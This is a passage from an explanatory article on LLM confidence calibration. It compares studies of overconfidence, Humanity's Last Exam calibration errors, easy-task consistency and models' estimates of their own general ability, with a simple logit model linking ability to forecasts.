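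A higher success rate could explain some of the fall in the Claude models' overconfidence, but it doesn't by itself improve ranking. Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment controls for accuracy more directly, because each model could solve half of the tasks it was offered. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after eight contracts. More capable models tended to learn more from those contracts, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

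Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared models' confidence and effort ratings with their accuracy on standard and hard tasks. On standard tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank as models got larger. On hard tasks, confidence remained much further from accuracy than effort ratings did, even for large models. This pattern would occur if models of every size gave high confidence ratings, but larger models succeeded often enough to justify those ratings only on standard tasks. The size of the gaps is uncertain because the ratings weren't probabilities.

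The three studies are easier to reconcile when calibration is considered separately from ranking. Higher success rates can explain both the drop in ECE that Tao and colleagues found and the shrinking gaps that Bhattacharyya and colleagues found. Ranking in the Qwen3 family improved mostly below 4 billion parameters, and the models that Barkan and colleagues tested are probably all larger than that, so the lack of a trend in two of the model families they tested is less surprising.

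The timing of a forecast may matter too. A model that has just worked through a multiple-choice question can base its confidence on how the work went, and a larger model may do that work better. Barkan and colleagues' advance forecasts lacked this information. But reasoning didn't help on their longer coding tasks, perhaps because a plausible patch can still fail tests that the model hasn't seen.

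The kind of task also affects ranking, and not always in the same direction. Tao and colleagues found that hedging separated right from wrong answers better in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that failures were easier to predict on recall tasks than on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. A trend measured on one set of tasks may therefore not hold on another.

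*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can use their confidence to make better choices, instead of asking them to state it. It finds increasingly strong evidence of this ability in frontier models released since early 2024, though the ability is still limited. This suggests that newer models may have made progress that their stated confidence doesn't show.

### Recent results for frontier models

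Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists MMLU-Pro among its legacy evaluations. More recent calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* publishes each model's accuracy and its calibration error, based on the confidence it states. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so squaring it gives approximately the reliability term.

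The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's results for named models as of February 18, 2026. The last two columns of the table are derived from those results.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Approximate reliability term | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 0.25 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 0.21 | 80% |
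| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 0.24 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 0.45 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 0.69 | 89% |

Gemini was the most accurate of these models, but its calibration error was slightly higher than Claude's. Claude's average confidence must have been below the highest that Gemini's could have been, which partly made up for Claude's lower accuracy.

On Scale's leaderboard, as updated on September 17, 2026, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39, while the bottom model had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89. The top model was 52 points more accurate and its calibration error was 50 points lower, as would happen if both models had a mean confidence a little above 90%.

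Calibration error doesn't depend on accuracy alone. The next two models on the leaderboard were both right on about 46% of the questions, but one had a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. The first model's mean confidence was at most 67%. The second model's reliability term was about 0.26, which is more than the uncertainty term of 0.25, so its forecasts would have a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 46% even if they separated right from wrong answers perfectly. Scale doesn't report AUROC or resolution, so these figures don't show whether either model was less confident in its wrong answers.

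Two features of the exam make older models look especially overconfident. The exam included a question only if several frontier models of the time failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. It therefore contains unusually many questions that those models got wrong, and newer models may look better calibrated partly because the questions weren't chosen for their failures. Some of the answer key was also wrong, and marking right answers as wrong raises the measured overconfidence. The encyclopedia article cites a July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The September 2026 update includes a year of corrections.

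Very easy tasks pose the opposite problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four related prompts.

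A model that always forecast 97% on such questions would be almost perfectly calibrated, but a user checking answers at random would have to review about 33 to find one error. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a user could find errors faster by checking questions about images first, without using the model's forecasts.

### Estimates of general ability

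Frontier models can also underestimate themselves. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 5, 2026) reports experiments in which models estimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although they belong to different tiers.

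Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date. Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves may come more from training text about earlier models than from their own behaviour. These are quick experiments by one researcher, and the explanation is tentative.

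An estimate of general ability is a single number, so it can't show which tasks a model will fail. It also doesn't translate directly into a chance of success. A model could underestimate its general ability and still forecast a 90% chance of success on a bug fix that it will get wrong, because the forecast also depends on how hard the task seems and how the model tends to state confidence.

A simple model of test results shows how the two could be connected. Let $a$ be a model's ability and $d$ a task's difficulty, and suppose its chance of success is

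$$p = \sigma(a - d),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability, as in Platt scaling. If the model underestimates $a$ by 1 but judges every $d$ correctly, all its forecasts have logits that are too low by 1. It forecasts 50% for tasks with a 73% chance of success, and 87% for tasks with a 95% chance. The forecasts are underconfident, but their order and resolution are unchanged, and recalibration can correct them by adding 1 to every logit. Errors in judging $d$ do more damage, because they differ from task to task and can put the tasks in the wrong order.

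If Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 made their forecasts this way, with the same estimate of $a$, they would give the same forecast for any task they judged equally difficult. The more capable model would then be less overconfident, or more underconfident, only because it succeeded more often. Variengien's experiments didn't test forecasts for individual tasks, so they don't show whether either model forecasts this way. Claude Opus 5 tended to underestimate its scores when rebuilding programs, which would fit an outdated estimate of its own ability, but GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its scores on the same kind of work.
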